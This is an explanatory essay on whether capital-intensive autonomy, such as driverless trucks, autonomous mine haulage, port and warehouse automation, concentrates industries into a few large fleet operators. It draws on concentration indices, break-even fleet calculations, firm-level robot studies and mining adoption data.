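# Does capital-intensive autonomy concentrate industries into a few large fleet operators?

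## The question and how concentration is measured

Driverless trucks haul freight on public roads and carry ore and waste rock out of open-pit mines. Automated cranes and carriers move containers through port terminals, and mobile robots move goods around warehouses. A firm that uses these autonomous machines stops paying operators to do that work and takes on the cost of equipment, software and remote supervision. These costs tend to favor large firms, which can spread them over more work. It is harder to say whether that advantage is enough to turn an industry of many small companies into one of a few large fleets, and the answer probably differs by industry.

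The American owner-operator, a trucker who owns the truck and drives it, is the clearest example. Schabas and Goodall, in *Owner-Operators' Outsized Impact On US Trucking Rates*, put the average owner-operator's net income at $70,000 a year. Part of that is pay for driving, and part is a return on the money invested in the truck. If the truck needs no driver, the pay for driving disappears, and anyone with enough money to buy a truck could earn the return. A person who owns one truck might still have a business, because they could pay for a driving system by the mile and run the truck for far more hours than one person can legally drive. But a company with thousands of trucks, or the firm that wrote the software, might offer the same haul at a price that the owner of a single truck cannot match.

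Autonomy means operating a machine without a person at its controls, though people may supervise from a distance. The operator is the firm that runs the machines and sells the service, such as a trucking company, mine, port terminal or warehouse. The autonomy supplier is the firm that develops and maintains the driving or control system, whether or not it also runs a fleet.

### The four layers of an autonomous service

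An owner-operator does several jobs at once, and autonomy makes it easier for different firms to do them. An autonomous service has four layers:

- the machine itself, which somebody has to buy, finance and insure;
- the driving system, meaning the sensors, computers and software that replace the person at the controls;
- supervision and maintenance, which covers the staff who watch from a control room, the technicians, and the people who go out when a machine stops in the wrong place;
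- finding customers and matching them to machines.

Concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales, can rise in one of these layers while it falls in another. A driving system costs a lot to develop but little to install on one more truck, so a few suppliers might end up serving everyone, even if thousands of owners still hold the trucks. The fourth layer has already separated from the others in American trucking, where brokers arrange loads for carriers they do not own. The federal trucking regulator listed 20,892 property brokers in 2019 and 28,351 in 2023.

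Concentration can differ widely between layers of the same industry. In the AI industry, Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored cloud computing at 1,410 and the advanced packaging of AI chips at 8,100 on an index where a monopoly scores 10,000, even though cloud computing depends on that packaging. The claim that autonomy will concentrate trucking is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer.

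### How the four industries were organised before autonomy

Trucking in the United States has hundreds of thousands of small firms. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *2024 Pocket Guide to Large Truck and Bus Statistics* (2025) lists 787,189 active carriers in December 2023, of which 418,526 had a single vehicle and 5,062 had more than a hundred. The total includes some bus companies and nearly 200,000 firms that haul only their own goods. Firms enter and leave the industry quickly. The number of one-vehicle carriers rose from 289,408 in 2019 to 445,673 in 2022, after a period of high freight rates, and then fell by about 27,000 in a year.

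Counts of firms exaggerate how scattered the trucks are, since a carrier with 10,000 trucks counts the same as a carrier with one. Schabas and Goodall counted tractors, the trucks that pull semitrailers, and found that carriers with fewer than five ran 23% of the 2.1 million in service, while the five biggest fleets ran 4%. So most tractors belong to fleets of at least five, but no fleet comes close to dominating. Carrier counts also leave out many owner-operators. Vertical IQ's *US Transportation and Warehousing Sector* implies roughly 880,000 trucking businesses without employees, about twice the number of one-vehicle carriers. Truckers who work under a larger carrier's registration probably account for much of the gap.

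Mining haulage is organized very differently. A mining company or its contractor runs the trucks inside the company's own pit, so haulage is mostly an internal cost and seldom a service sold by the load to outside customers. Fleets are large and few. In July 2025 BHP had 360 driverless trucks and Rio Tinto had 305, according to Mining Technology, and both companies also run trucks with drivers. *Accelerating the electrification of heavy vehicles* (ABB, 2026) counts about 28,000 haul trucks worldwide, though it may well cover only the bigger models. Metal prices probably affect which miners are large more than haulage costs do. Six of the eight companies new to the top 40 in PwC's 2026 ranking mined precious metals.

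A container terminal is a single site, most often of about 30 hectares, which the operator usually leases long-term from a port authority. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminals of the World's Major Terminal Operators, 2021* lists four groups with about 50 terminals each. The consultancy Drewry found that 19 global operators handled 49.9% of the world's container traffic in 2025, up from 48.8% the year before (reported in India Seatrade News, 2026).

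Warehousing is the hardest of the four to measure, because many retailers and manufacturers run their own warehouses and sell no storage, while others hire a logistics company to store and ship for them. Vertical IQ reports 237,500 employers in American transport and warehousing, with the 50 largest taking 40% of revenue. That sector also includes airlines and parcel companies, so the 40% share is only a loose measure of concentration in warehousing.

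### Shares and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

A firm's market share is its sales divided by all sales in the market. The simplest measure of concentration adds up the shares of the four largest firms. This four-firm share averaged 34.7% across the several hundred narrow industries of the US Economic Census in 2022, according to American Action Forum's *Are Monopolies Really a Growing Feature of the U.S. Economy?* For container terminals worldwide, it was lower, at 25.3% in 2024. Diario del Puerto (2026) reprinted the shares calculated by the trade paper Lloyd's List, in which PSA of Singapore had 7.2%, China Merchants Ports 6.6%, COSCO Shipping Ports 5.8% and APM Terminals 5.7%.

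The four-firm share has an obvious weakness. It is 100% for a market with four equal firms, and also 100% for a market in which one firm has 97% and three others have 1% each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) gets round this by squaring each firm's percentage share before adding them up:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

Squaring gives large shares extra weight. Four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500, while four firms with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% score 9,412. A hundred equal firms score 100 × 1² = 100, and a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by (*a* + *b*)² − (*a*² + *b*²) = 2*ab*, so a firm with 20% that buys a firm with 5% adds 200 points.

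Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is often the easiest way to read the HHI.

| Market | Four-firm share | HHI | Equal firms with the same HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trucking, by tractors | at most 4% | under 100 | over 100 |
| A hundred equal firms | 4% | 100 | 100 |
| Container terminals worldwide, 2024 | 25% | about 240 to 300 | 33 to 42 |
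| Six equal firms | 67% | 1,667 | 6 |
| Four equal firms | 100% | 2,500 | 4 |
| Shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 | 100% | 9,412 | 1.1 |

The ten terminal operators on the Lloyd's List ranking together contribute 237 points to the concentration index. Each of the others has at most 1.1% of the market, so all of them combined could add only about 60 more. In trucking, the five biggest fleets together have 4% of tractors, so no other carrier can have more than 0.8%, which limits the index to about 80. Tractor counts are a rough substitute for sales here, but using them could hardly change the result.

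American antitrust agencies use the index to screen mergers, treating a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated, according to the Justice Department's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024). A market split equally among five firms scores 2,000, so it counts as highly concentrated, but one split equally among six does not. These cut-offs are a matter of judgement. The agencies set them in 1982, raised them in 2010 and restored the original ones in 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Guideline 1*. The FTC, which also reviews mergers, has since confirmed that the 2023 guidelines remain in effect.

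### National and local concentration

All of these numbers depend on the market's boundaries. Suppose ten towns of equal size each have one shop, and each shop has a different owner. The HHI is 10,000 in every town and 1,000 for the country as a whole. A national chain then opens a branch in each town and takes half of the town's sales. The local HHI drops to 5,000 because two shops now split each town's sales equally. The national HHI rises to 2,750 because one firm now has half of all sales.

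Something like this seems to have happened across much of the American economy. *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter, 2021) uses a commercial database of sales and employment at individual business sites from 1990 to 2014. Average concentration rose nationally but fell in metropolitan areas, counties and postal districts, with steeper falls in smaller areas. Industries in which local concentration fell accounted for 78% of employment and 72% of sales. The biggest firms contributed to the local decline. When Walmart opened a store, the HHI in that postal district dropped by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 1,500 points on the usual scale. Some rivals closed, but the area had more competing shops than before for at least seven years.

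Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues left out mining and transportation, reasoning that geography ties such industries to particular places. Their industry classification also puts port terminals and public warehouses under transportation. Their evidence therefore shows that the two trends can diverge, but it doesn't directly cover the four industries here. The rise in national concentration is also less settled than they suggest. They call it uncontroversial, but the American Action Forum, a think tank sceptical of stricter antitrust policy, found the average four-firm share almost unchanged between 2002 (35.0%) and 2022. The think tank's broader industry categories and later period may explain some of the disagreement.

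Ports show why the market boundary matters. A worldwide HHI below 300 looks very competitive, but a ship with cargo for one city can choose only among the terminals in or near that city, and there may be one or two. Analysts also usually divide a terminal's traffic among its part-owners, so a terminal that ships deal with as one operator can be counted as two. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Largest Global Container Terminal Operators by Equity-Based Throughput, 2018-24* gives the example of a terminal handling 100,000 containers under a 75/25 split, which counts as 75,000 for one group and 25,000 for the other.

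The right market boundary depends on whose interests are at stake. A shipper cares how many carriers will bid on its route. Someone who owns one truck also has reason to care about national concentration. If the same ten fleets competed on every route, a shipper in a remote town might have more choice than now, but several hundred thousand small carriers would be gone.

### Market power, efficient scale and bargaining power

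Even when the market boundary is drawn correctly, a high HHI does not establish market power, which is the ability to hold prices well above cost without losing too many customers. Akimitsu reviews economists' main reasons for caution, including the antitrust economist Carl Shapiro's point that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers from worse ones, in which case prices may well fall. Market power also depends on how easily new firms can enter. Schabas and Goodall count about 70,000 operating certificates issued to new US carriers each year during the pandemic, 59% more than in 2019. With newcomers arriving at that pace, a carrier that won a large share of a route would have trouble sustaining a rate increase. If autonomy made entry slower or more expensive, a carrier with the same share would have more market power, even if the HHI did not change.

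How many firms an industry can support depends largely on minimum efficient scale, the smallest size at which a firm reaches roughly the lowest attainable cost per unit. In trucking with drivers, that size appears to be very small. One-truck carriers have survived for decades beside fleets of thousands, which would be unlikely if they cost much more to run per mile. This evidence is only suggestive, because some owner-operators survive by accepting less for their own time. Concentration depends largely on efficient scale relative to the size of the market. If a driverless carrier needed 500 tractors to reach the lowest cost, the 2.1 million tractors in America would still leave room for 4,200 carriers. One-truck firms would struggle to compete, but the HHI would barely change. If it needed a quarter of all tractors, there would be room for only four carriers. The same arithmetic applies to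 each layer separately, and the driving system may have a far larger efficient scale than the fleet that uses it.

Bargaining power is the ability to get a larger share of the gain from a deal, and it depends mainly on each side's alternatives to that deal. Suppose a driving system costs the supplier $20 a day to provide and saves a trucking company $100 a day. Any price between $20 and $100 leaves both better off, and the gain to divide is $80. If a second supplier offers an equally good system for $40, the trucking company will pay no more than $40 and keep at least $60. With no second supplier, the price could go close to $100, and nearly all of the gain would go to the supplier, however many trucks the company owned. A large fleet might get better terms than a single owner if it could credibly threaten to keep its drivers, build its own system, or take away enough business to hurt the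 supplier.

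## How replacing an operator's wage with fixed costs favours larger firms

A driver's wage grows with the miles driven. A carrier with one truck pays one driver and a carrier with a thousand trucks pays a thousand, so size does little to lower this cost per mile. Autonomy replaces the wage with some costs that still grow with the miles, such as the supplier's fee, sensor repairs and roadside help, and others that stay about the same whatever the size of the fleet. Staffing a control room around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs, even if it serves only two trucks. A larger fleet can spread these fixed costs over more miles.

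### The break-even fleet

Suppose a driver costs *w* dollars per mile and the running cost of autonomy is *s* dollars per mile. Each truck covers *m* miles a year, and the firm pays a fixed cost of *F* dollars a year if it runs any autonomous trucks at all. A fleet of *n* trucks then saves *nm*(*w* − *s*) a year on driving, and autonomy pays only if that saving exceeds *F*. The fleet must be larger than

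$$n^* = \frac{F}{m\,(w - s)}$$

As an invented example of the formula, suppose the fixed cost is $3 million a year, each truck covers 200,000 miles a year, a driver costs $0.80 a mile and autonomy costs $0.30 a mile to run. Each truck then saves $100,000 a year, so the carrier needs 30 trucks to cover the fixed cost. The table shows how the break-even fleet size changes with *F* and *s*.

| Yearly fixed cost | *s* = $0.30 (saves $0.50 a mile) | *s* = $0.55 (saves $0.25) | *s* = $0.70 (saves $0.10) |
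|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 3 trucks | 6 trucks | 15 trucks |
| $3 million | 30 trucks | 60 trucks | 150 trucks |
| $30 million | 300 trucks | 600 trucks | 1,500 trucks |

The break-even fleet grows in proportion to *F* and increasingly fast as *s* approaches *w*. If *s* is as high as *w*, autonomy doesn't pay at any fleet size. The supplier's fee is part of *s*, so the supplier's pricing partly determines which carriers can automate. With a fixed cost of $3 million, a fee increase of 40 cents a mile would raise the break-even fleet from 30 trucks to 150.

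Above the threshold, the advantage of size shrinks as fleets grow. The net saving per mile is (*w* − *s*) − *F*/(*nm*), which with the original numbers comes to 12.5 cents for a fleet of 40 trucks, 45 cents for 300 and 49.5 cents for 3,000. The 4.5-cent difference between the two larger fleets might decide some contracts, but it is small compared with the lead both have over a carrier that still pays drivers.

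So a threshold of 30 trucks would be very bad for one-truck carriers, but it would not produce an industry of giant firms. For the threshold to reach a quarter of America's 2.1 million tractors, *F* would have to be $52.5 billion a year, far more than any carrier's control rooms will cost.

The formula leaves out the purchase price of the truck, which a driverless carrier can spread over more miles, and assumes that every carrier pays the same for driving. An owner-operator who accepts $0.50 a mile for the driving saves only $0.20 by automating, which raises the break-even fleet to 75 trucks. Low pay might therefore keep small carriers with drivers in business, at least until automated rivals cut their rates.

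### Who bears the fixed cost

How much *F* favors large operators depends on who pays it. Costs that are fixed for each machine belong in *s*. The sensors and computers on a truck, for example, cost the same however far it drives, but every truck needs its own set, so a large fleet can't spread that cost over more trucks, though it may get a bulk discount.

Other costs are fixed for each site, so the number of trucks per site can matter more than the size of the firm. Suppose each terminal needs $3 million a year of its own staff and equipment. A carrier with 300 trucks spread over 20 terminals has only 15 at each and would lose money on autonomy at all of them, while a local carrier with 40 trucks at one terminal would profit from it.

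The supplier bears the cost of developing the driving system. If a supplier spends $1 billion a year and its system runs on 100,000 trucks, each covering 200,000 miles, the development cost is 5 cents a mile. If the system runs on only 10,000 trucks, the cost is 50 cents a mile, which would wipe out the saving in the example. A supplier that charges by the mile, as under the subscription model, turns its fixed cost into part of each operator's *s*. The operator's remaining *F* might then be small enough for a single truck to break even. This moves the pressure to concentrate from the operators to the suppliers.

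### From lower costs to market shares

Knowing which fleets gain from automating is not enough to predict market shares, which also depend on what the adopters do with their lower costs. Economists have studied this mainly with factory robots. Firooz, Liu and Wang, in *Automation and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, built a model of an economy in which firms differ in productivity. Each firm can produce with workers alone, or with workers and robots. Robots lower the cost of each extra unit, but a firm that uses them pays a fixed cost every quarter. The model draws this cost at random and scales it up for more productive firms. A firm with productivity *φ* uses robots if the extra profit covers the fixed cost:

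$$\pi_{\text{robots}}(\phi) - \pi_{\text{workers}}(\phi) \geq \kappa\phi$$

Here *π* is profit before the fixed cost and *κ* is the random draw. This is the break-even condition again, with profit in place of savings on driving. Productive firms sell more, so a lower unit cost is worth more to them, and they are more likely to automate. Their lower costs then let them expand and take sales from firms that still rely on workers alone.

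In this model, employment concentrates less than sales because the firms that expand use robots for part of the extra work. They also charge higher markups (the ratio of price to the cost of an extra unit) as they grow, which adds to their sales but not their staff. Trucking could follow the same pattern, with a few carriers hauling much more of the freight without employing many more people.

Cheaper robots have two opposing effects on concentration. Firms that already use them, mostly large ones, save more and grow. But some medium-sized firms start using robots and win back sales from the largest. In the trucking example, a fall in *s* from $0.70 to $0.30 saves fleets above 150 trucks another 40 cents a mile, and it also leads fleets of 30 to 150 trucks to replace their drivers. In the model, concentration rises while few firms use robots and may fall once most do. When Firooz and colleagues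 removed the fixed cost, every firm used robots, and the price of robots had no effect on concentration.

They also looked for the link in data on American manufacturing from 2007 to 2018. For 12 broad industries, they compared the number of industrial robots per thousand workers with the share of sales held by the top 1% of listed firms. A tenfold rise in robots per worker was associated with an increase of about 5 percentage points in that share, which averaged 31%.

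That correlation could mislead, because an industry whose leading firms are pulling ahead for some other reason might also buy more robots. Firooz and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects robot use but should have no other connection to concentration in America. They chose robot use one year earlier in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which adopted robots sooner, partly because their populations were aging faster. They predicted American robot use from European robot use, then related only the predicted part to concentration.

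With this method, a tenfold rise in robots per worker went with a top share about 9 points higher. The estimate is imprecise, with a rough 95% range from almost nothing to about 17 points. The effect on the top firms' share of employment was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The instrument would give distorted results if a shock hit the same industry on both sides of the Atlantic, or if European robots drove weak European firms out of business and left their customers to large American ones. The authors caution against treating these estimates as direct evidence of cause and effect. The sample leaves out carmaking, a heavy user of robots, because it contained fewer than ten listed firms.

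To judge how much the mechanism might matter, they set the model's parameters to match American manufacturing, where 8.7% of firms used robots and employed 45.1% of the workers. They then cut the price of robots by 40%, as happened between 2002 and 2016. In the model, the top 1% of firms' share of sales rose from 26.2% to 27.7%, and their share of employment rose by 1.0 point. The actual sales share of the four largest firms in the average manufacturing industry rose by about 3 points between 1997 and 2012, so they conclude that cheaper robots explain about half of the increase.

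That conclusion depends heavily on the model. When the authors assumed that markups stay constant as firms grow, the explained share rose from 49% to 95%, which they consider implausible. Even the observed change, 3 points over 15 years, is tiny compared with the change needed to make trucking an industry of a few large fleets.

### Which firms bought robots, and what happened to their rivals

Firm-level data can show whether the firms that expanded were the ones that automated, which industry averages can't. In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) used customs and tax records, a government survey and robot sellers' client lists to identify which French manufacturers bought robots between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 of the 55,390 firms did, but they accounted for about 20% of employment and value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services). Larger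 firms were much more likely to buy robots.

| Workers in 2010 | Firms | Firms that bought robots | Share that bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 | 21 | 12 | 57.1% |
| 250 to 5,000 | 1,114 | 169 | 15.2% |
| 10 to 250 | 19,975 | 380 | 1.9% |
| 10 or fewer | 34,280 | 37 | 0.1% |

A large fixed cost would produce this pattern, but large firms might also be better managed or make products that suit robots. The data may also miss some small buyers, because firms that imported three or fewer robots from elsewhere in the European Union often didn't have to report them to customs, and the other records probably include only some of these purchases.

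Over the five years, the value added of robot buyers grew about 20% more than that of comparable firms in the same industry, and their total hours of work grew about 11% more. The gaps shrink to about 9% and 5% when larger firms are given more weight. Robot buyers that exported also seem to have cut their export prices by between 1% and 6%, which suggests they passed on some of the savings to win customers.

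Robot adoption hurt competing firms. When robot buyers' share of a firm's market was 10 percentage points higher, the firm's hours worked fell by about 2.5%. Its value added fell by about 2%, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that robot adoption raised industry employment by 0.7% through the buyers and lowered it by 3.9% through their competitors.

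The main doubt is about which firms chose to buy robots. A firm that expects to grow has more reason to invest in them, and the study acknowledges that this could inflate the buyers' gains. It could also explain some of the rivals' losses, since a growing firm would have taken customers from others even without robots. The study controls for each firm's initial size, productivity, industry and location, which helps but doesn't rule out this explanation.

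In *Robots and the Rise of European Superstar Firms*, Südekum, Stiebale and Woessner (2020) studied firms in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Finland and Sweden from 2004 to 2013. They had robot counts for each industry but not for each firm, so they examined how different firms fared as their industry added robots. Over five years, a doubling of an industry's robots was associated with about 1.3% higher productivity in the top fifth of firms by initial productivity, and no clear change in the rest. The tenth of firms with the highest initial markups raised them by about 3%, while most other firms' markups fell by 1% to 2%.

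The sales results are the most relevant to concentration, and they are less dramatic than the title suggests. A doubling of robots was associated with about 5% lower sales for the smallest tenth of firms and 3% to 4% higher sales for firms in the seventh to ninth tenths by size. The gain for the largest tenth was slightly smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Robots seem to have hurt the smallest firms without clearly helping the largest more than those just below them. The study follows only firms present at both ends of a five-year period, so it can't show whether small firms closed.

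Some findings also weaken under other methods. The rise in the top firms' markups disappeared with a more flexible formula for how inputs produce output. When Südekum and colleagues used robot installations in other countries as an instrument, the estimated gains in productivity and markups for the top fifth were mostly similar in size but too imprecise to be strong evidence. The fall in markups among firms that started with low or middling markups was more robust.

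### From factories to transport and services

Both firm-level studies suggest that large manufacturers gain more from robots than small ones do, and the French data suggest that part of the gain comes at rivals' expense. These findings may not apply to trucks, mines, ports and warehouses.

The first problem is that the data use a narrow definition of a robot. The American and European figures come from the International Federation of Robotics, whose definition covers reprogrammable machines that handle objects and move along at least three axes, such as welding arms. It excludes automated storage and retrieval systems in warehouses, and it doesn't cover driverless trucks either. There is also little to study outside factories, since only about 2% of all American firms used robots in the survey that Firooz and colleagues drew on.

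A factory with low costs can ship its goods across a country and take sales from distant rivals without opening a new site. But a port terminal can't serve ships that need to unload somewhere else, and a carrier has to put trucks on a route before it can win freight there. An operator with lower costs would probably still expand in ports and trucking, but it might need more sites, each of which could bring its own fixed cost.

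However, a factory has to fit robots to its own production line, which may account for much of the cost that deters small firms. A driving system does nearly the same job on every truck on a given highway. If the supplier does most of the fitting, adoption may rise less steeply with firm size in trucking than it did in French manufacturing. That would matter a great deal to American carriers, because more than half have a single vehicle and would be in the French study's smallest group, where one firm in a thousand bought robots. Mines and ports are more like factories, because each has its own layout and equipment.

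In the European study, Südekum and colleagues also looked for this pattern in spending on computers and communications equipment, on software and databases, and on research. None of these disproportionately helped the firms that were already most productive or had the highest markups. The researchers suggest that the fixed costs of computers and software had fallen so far that most firms already used them, though they add that the effects might be larger in services. If they are right about the fixed costs, autonomy may favor large operators mostly while it is new and hard to install. This would fit the model in which very cheap robots stop raising concentration.

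### A century of larger firms, and the effect of a growing market

*100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses American tax statistics from 1918 to 2018, which cover services as well as factories. The top 1% of corporations held 70% of corporate assets in 1931 and 97% in 2018. Their share of sales rose from 60% in 1959 to 80% in 2018. Concentration rose faster in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. In services, the top 1% held an average of 46% of assets in the 1930s, 57% in the 1970s and 87% in the 2010s.

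These figures measure national concentration, which can rise while concentration in individual markets falls. The top 1% of corporations in 2010 was about 58,000 firms. The figures are of little use for trucking, because the tax statistics group transport with telephone and power companies. In mining, the top 1% already held 89% of assets in the 1990s, so driverless trucks can't explain most of the rise there.

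The rise in concentration seems to follow technology to some extent. In a 2021 draft, Kwon and colleagues found that the timing and size of the increase in each industry closely matched how intensively it invested in research and information technology. A firm can spread both kinds of spending over more sales as it grows, much like the *F* in the trucking example. Output also grew faster in industries where concentration rose more, which fits economies of scale better than dominant firms holding back supply. But these are correlations across broad industries, and the published article lists other explanations economists have proposed, including weaker antitrust enforcement, demographic change and low interest rates.

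Output growth may offset the effect of fixed costs on concentration. Automation makes output cheaper, so customers buy more of it, and the larger market may have room for more firms even if each has to be larger. Suppose autonomy cuts a freight rate from $2.00 to $1.60 a mile. If each 1% cut in price raises the amount shipped by about 1%, freight volume grows by 25%. If each 1% cut raises it by about 2%, volume grows by 56%. If the smallest efficient firm has to be 50% larger, the market has room for 17% fewer firms in the first case and 4% more in the second.

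This effect can't keep the one-truck carrier from the earlier example in business. If the smallest efficient fleet grows from one truck to 30, freight would have to grow thirtyfold to support as many firms as before. The objection is stronger where automation raises the efficient size only a little, or where demand responds strongly to price.

Ferrari and Queirós (2023), in *Firm Heterogeneity, Market Power and Macroeconomic Fragility*, include both forces in a model of the whole economy. When more labor and capital are available, more firms can cover the fixed cost of operating, and the extra competition raises wages and returns to capital, which draws in more of both. Higher fixed costs and wider productivity gaps have the opposite effect, because small firms then shut down after milder shocks. The paper is about slow recovery from recessions rather than automation, so its model shows only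 that either force could outweigh the other.

As a market grows, the number of firms and the share held by the largest can also rise together. Kwon and colleagues count 281,000 American service corporations in 1970 and 2.27 million in 2010. Over that period, the top 1% greatly increased their share of assets. Part of that increase might have come from the top 1% including more firms as the total grew, but the share of the 5,000 largest service businesses rose as well.

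## Mining haulage: fixed costs that belong to the site

Open-pit mining is the clearest example of an industry in which autonomy has a fixed cost for each site. Driverless haul trucks need a digital map of the pit, a radio network and a control room, none of which can be moved to another mine. One set can serve ten trucks or several hundred. If these costs are large, autonomy should favor big mines, though not necessarily big mining companies.

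### How an autonomous haulage system works

A haul truck repeats the same short trip all day. An excavator fills it, and it climbs out of the pit to a crusher or waste dump, tips its load and returns. An autonomous haulage system combines trucks, positioning, a radio network and control software to do this with nobody in the cab.

The system starts with a digital map of the roads, loading areas and dumps. Staff have to keep it current because digging changes the shape of the pit. Trucks at a coal mine in Inner Mongolia now do part of this work, collecting map data as they drive and updating the map within minutes, according to Mining Technology's *Yimin coal mine*. Each truck finds its place on the map by satellite, with a correction signal because ordinary satellite positioning is too imprecise for huge trucks passing each other on a dirt road. Radar, laser scanners and cameras watch for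 obstacles.

The radio network carries each truck's position to the control room and instructions back to the truck. A truck that loses contact will usually stop, so a weak signal reduces production. *Mine Planning Adaptations for the Integration of Autonomous Haulage Systems* (2026), a review of 45 studies, recommends that mines plan from the outset for a private 4G or 5G network with backup. In the control room, dispatch software sends trucks to excavators and sets which truck gives way at a junction. Human controllers handle problems the software can't resolve, such as an unidentified object on the road.

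People still drive excavators, graders and pickups in pits where driverless trucks run, so the mine sets aside an area for the trucks and controls who enters it. Vehicles with drivers carry positioning equipment so that the system can slow or stop driverless trucks near them. A crew repairing a road can close it in the software first.

### Which costs come once per mine

Rollins, in the trade publication Skillings, separates per-truck costs from per-site costs. Each truck needs sensors, control hardware, backup braking and steering, and specialized maintenance. Each site needs a wireless network, precise positioning, a control room, traffic management, a digital model of the mine and staff training. The division isn't exact. A wide pit needs more radio masts than a compact one with the same number of trucks. A company with several mines can also supervise them all from one remote center,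 which turns part of the site cost into a company cost.

Public figures for site costs are scarce. Chen, Cheng and colleagues report in *Autonomous electric trucks drive China's shift to smart, green mining* that a limestone quarry in Shanxi, northern China, has spent more than 60 million yuan (about $8.6 million) on automation and digital systems since 2020. The quarry runs eight driverless trucks, so it has spent over $1 million per truck. That figure probably overstates the cost of autonomy because the program included other systems, but many of those would have cost little more for a fleet of 20.

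Site costs also seem to be falling. Moore's *AHS for the masses* (2022) described the established systems from Komatsu and Caterpillar as expensive and increasingly dependent on the latest network infrastructure. EACON, the largest Chinese autonomy supplier in mining, has since run trucks over public 4G networks, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). At one Chinese coal mine, it went from initial setup to full operation without safety drivers in 17 days, according to Kalkine Media's *EACON Mining secures new contract*. EACON already had experience with similar coal mines, so a first metal mine in a new country would presumably take longer.

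### How many trucks, and who adopted first

Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th ultra-class driverless truck, which carries 290 tonnes, at Nevada Gold Mines in the United States in April 2026 (Komatsu, 2026). Caterpillar had 827 driverless trucks at work at the end of 2025, up from 690 a year earlier (InvestMETS, *Caterpillar powers on*, 2026). It had 100 in 2017 and wants more than 2,000 by 2030 (International Mining, *Caterpillar sets out to hit over 2,000 autonomous mining trucks by 2030*, 2025). Together the two fleets make up about 6.5% of the 28,000 haul trucks that ABB counts worldwide.

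China has far more driverless mining trucks. EACON estimates that about 6,000 were active there at the end of June 2026, some 1,500 of them new that year, and that it supplied the driving system for more than half. CiDi, a competitor, has shipped over 1,900. Desai's *China Deployed 87% of the World's New Autonomous Mining Trucks Last Year* reports that China accounted for 1,528 of the 1,752 autonomous trucks that mines worldwide added between July 2024 and July 2025.

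Truck counts exaggerate China's share of the material moved because its trucks are smaller. One of the largest Chinese sites uses 45-, 70- and 100-ton trucks, according to CNMRA, a Chinese mobile-robot industry website. Caterpillar's driverless trucks for large mines range from 190 to 370 tonnes, according to the company's *Cat MineStar Command for hauling manages the autonomous ecosystem*.

Outside China, the biggest miners adopted autonomous haulage first. Komatsu began selling its system in 2008, and early users included the Chilean state copper company Codelco and Rio Tinto's iron ore mines in Western Australia. Fortescue, another Australian iron ore miner, became the first company to use Caterpillar's system on a commercial scale in 2012, according to Caterpillar (2026). Adoption spread slowly to more companies. Caterpillar's system was at 17 mines with nine customers in an early count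 by Power Progress' *Caterpillar surpasses 3 billion tonnes hauled autonomously*, and at 23 sites with 13 customers in 2022, when Moore counted 540 trucks, an average of 23 per site and 42 per customer. By about then, mid-sized miners were also looking for autonomous systems, a supplier told Inside Unmanned Systems' *Autonomy Scales Up in Mining*.

This order fits a high fixed cost per site, since the largest miners tend to have the largest pits. But it would also fit a high fixed cost per company, because the first adopters had to pay engineers to work with an unproven system, and a firm with a dozen mines could reuse what it learned.

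### What the mines gained

Rio Tinto's figures are the most widely cited. Its driverless trucks each worked about 700 more hours in 2017 than its trucks with drivers, at about 15% lower cost. The 2026 review also reports a 13% rise in productivity for the company. The extra hours alone would account for this rise if a truck with a driver worked about 5,400 hours a year. Driverless trucks gain these hours by working through shift changes and breaks.

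| Measure | Reported gain | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per truck | about 700 more a year | Rio Tinto, on its own mines |
| Operating cost | about 15% lower | Rio Tinto, on its own mines |
| Productivity | up to 30% higher | Caterpillar, on its customers' trucks |
| Tire and brake life | 40% longer | Komatsu, on its customers' trucks |
| Staff per truck | from 4.5 to under 0.8 | earlier studies cited in the 2026 review |
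| Fuel use | about 13% lower | earlier studies cited in the 2026 review |

All the cost and output figures come from firms that bought or sell the systems. Mining companies also probably automated their most suitable pits first, so the next mine might gain less. Estimates for China are lower, with the China National Coal Association putting the fall in operating costs at about 8% in mines that had adopted the systems, according to Xataka On's *Data Replacing Humans*.

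CiDi compared nine driverless trucks with nine driven ones, running both groups 16 hours a day, according to International Mining. The test measures how much a truck moves in an hour and excludes any gain from running longer. In a separate deployment, 56 CiDi trucks share roads with about 500 driven ones, and their efficiency is comparable to human drivers', according to CNMRA. If so, most of the saving comes from wages and longer running hours, and a mine that works one shift a day can expect to save much less.

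### The smallest fleet that pays

A Caterpillar vice president told Rowland, in *State of the (autonomous) haul*, that the company's early adopters had fleets of more than 70 trucks and that it now considers autonomy viable at mines with fewer than 15. Caterpillar sells the technology and gives no costs to support this claim. The first fleets may also have been large because their operators were willing to take the risk, rather than because autonomy needed that many trucks to break even.

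A rough calculation makes the lower figure believable for very large trucks. Suncor, a Canadian oil sands company with 91 driverless ultra-class trucks, aimed to save at least $175 million a year, according to AusIMM's *IMARC 2025 productivity and innovation spotlight on automation*. That is about $1.9 million a truck. Even at half that saving, 15 trucks would cover about $14 million a year in site costs.

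Several sites run even fewer trucks.

| Site | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|
| Luck Stone quarry, Virginia | 4 |
| Havana Pit gold mine, Western Australia | 6 |
| Limestone quarry, Shanxi | 8 |
| Coal mine in Shuozhou, Shanxi | 9 |
| Bagdad copper mine, Arizona | 33 |
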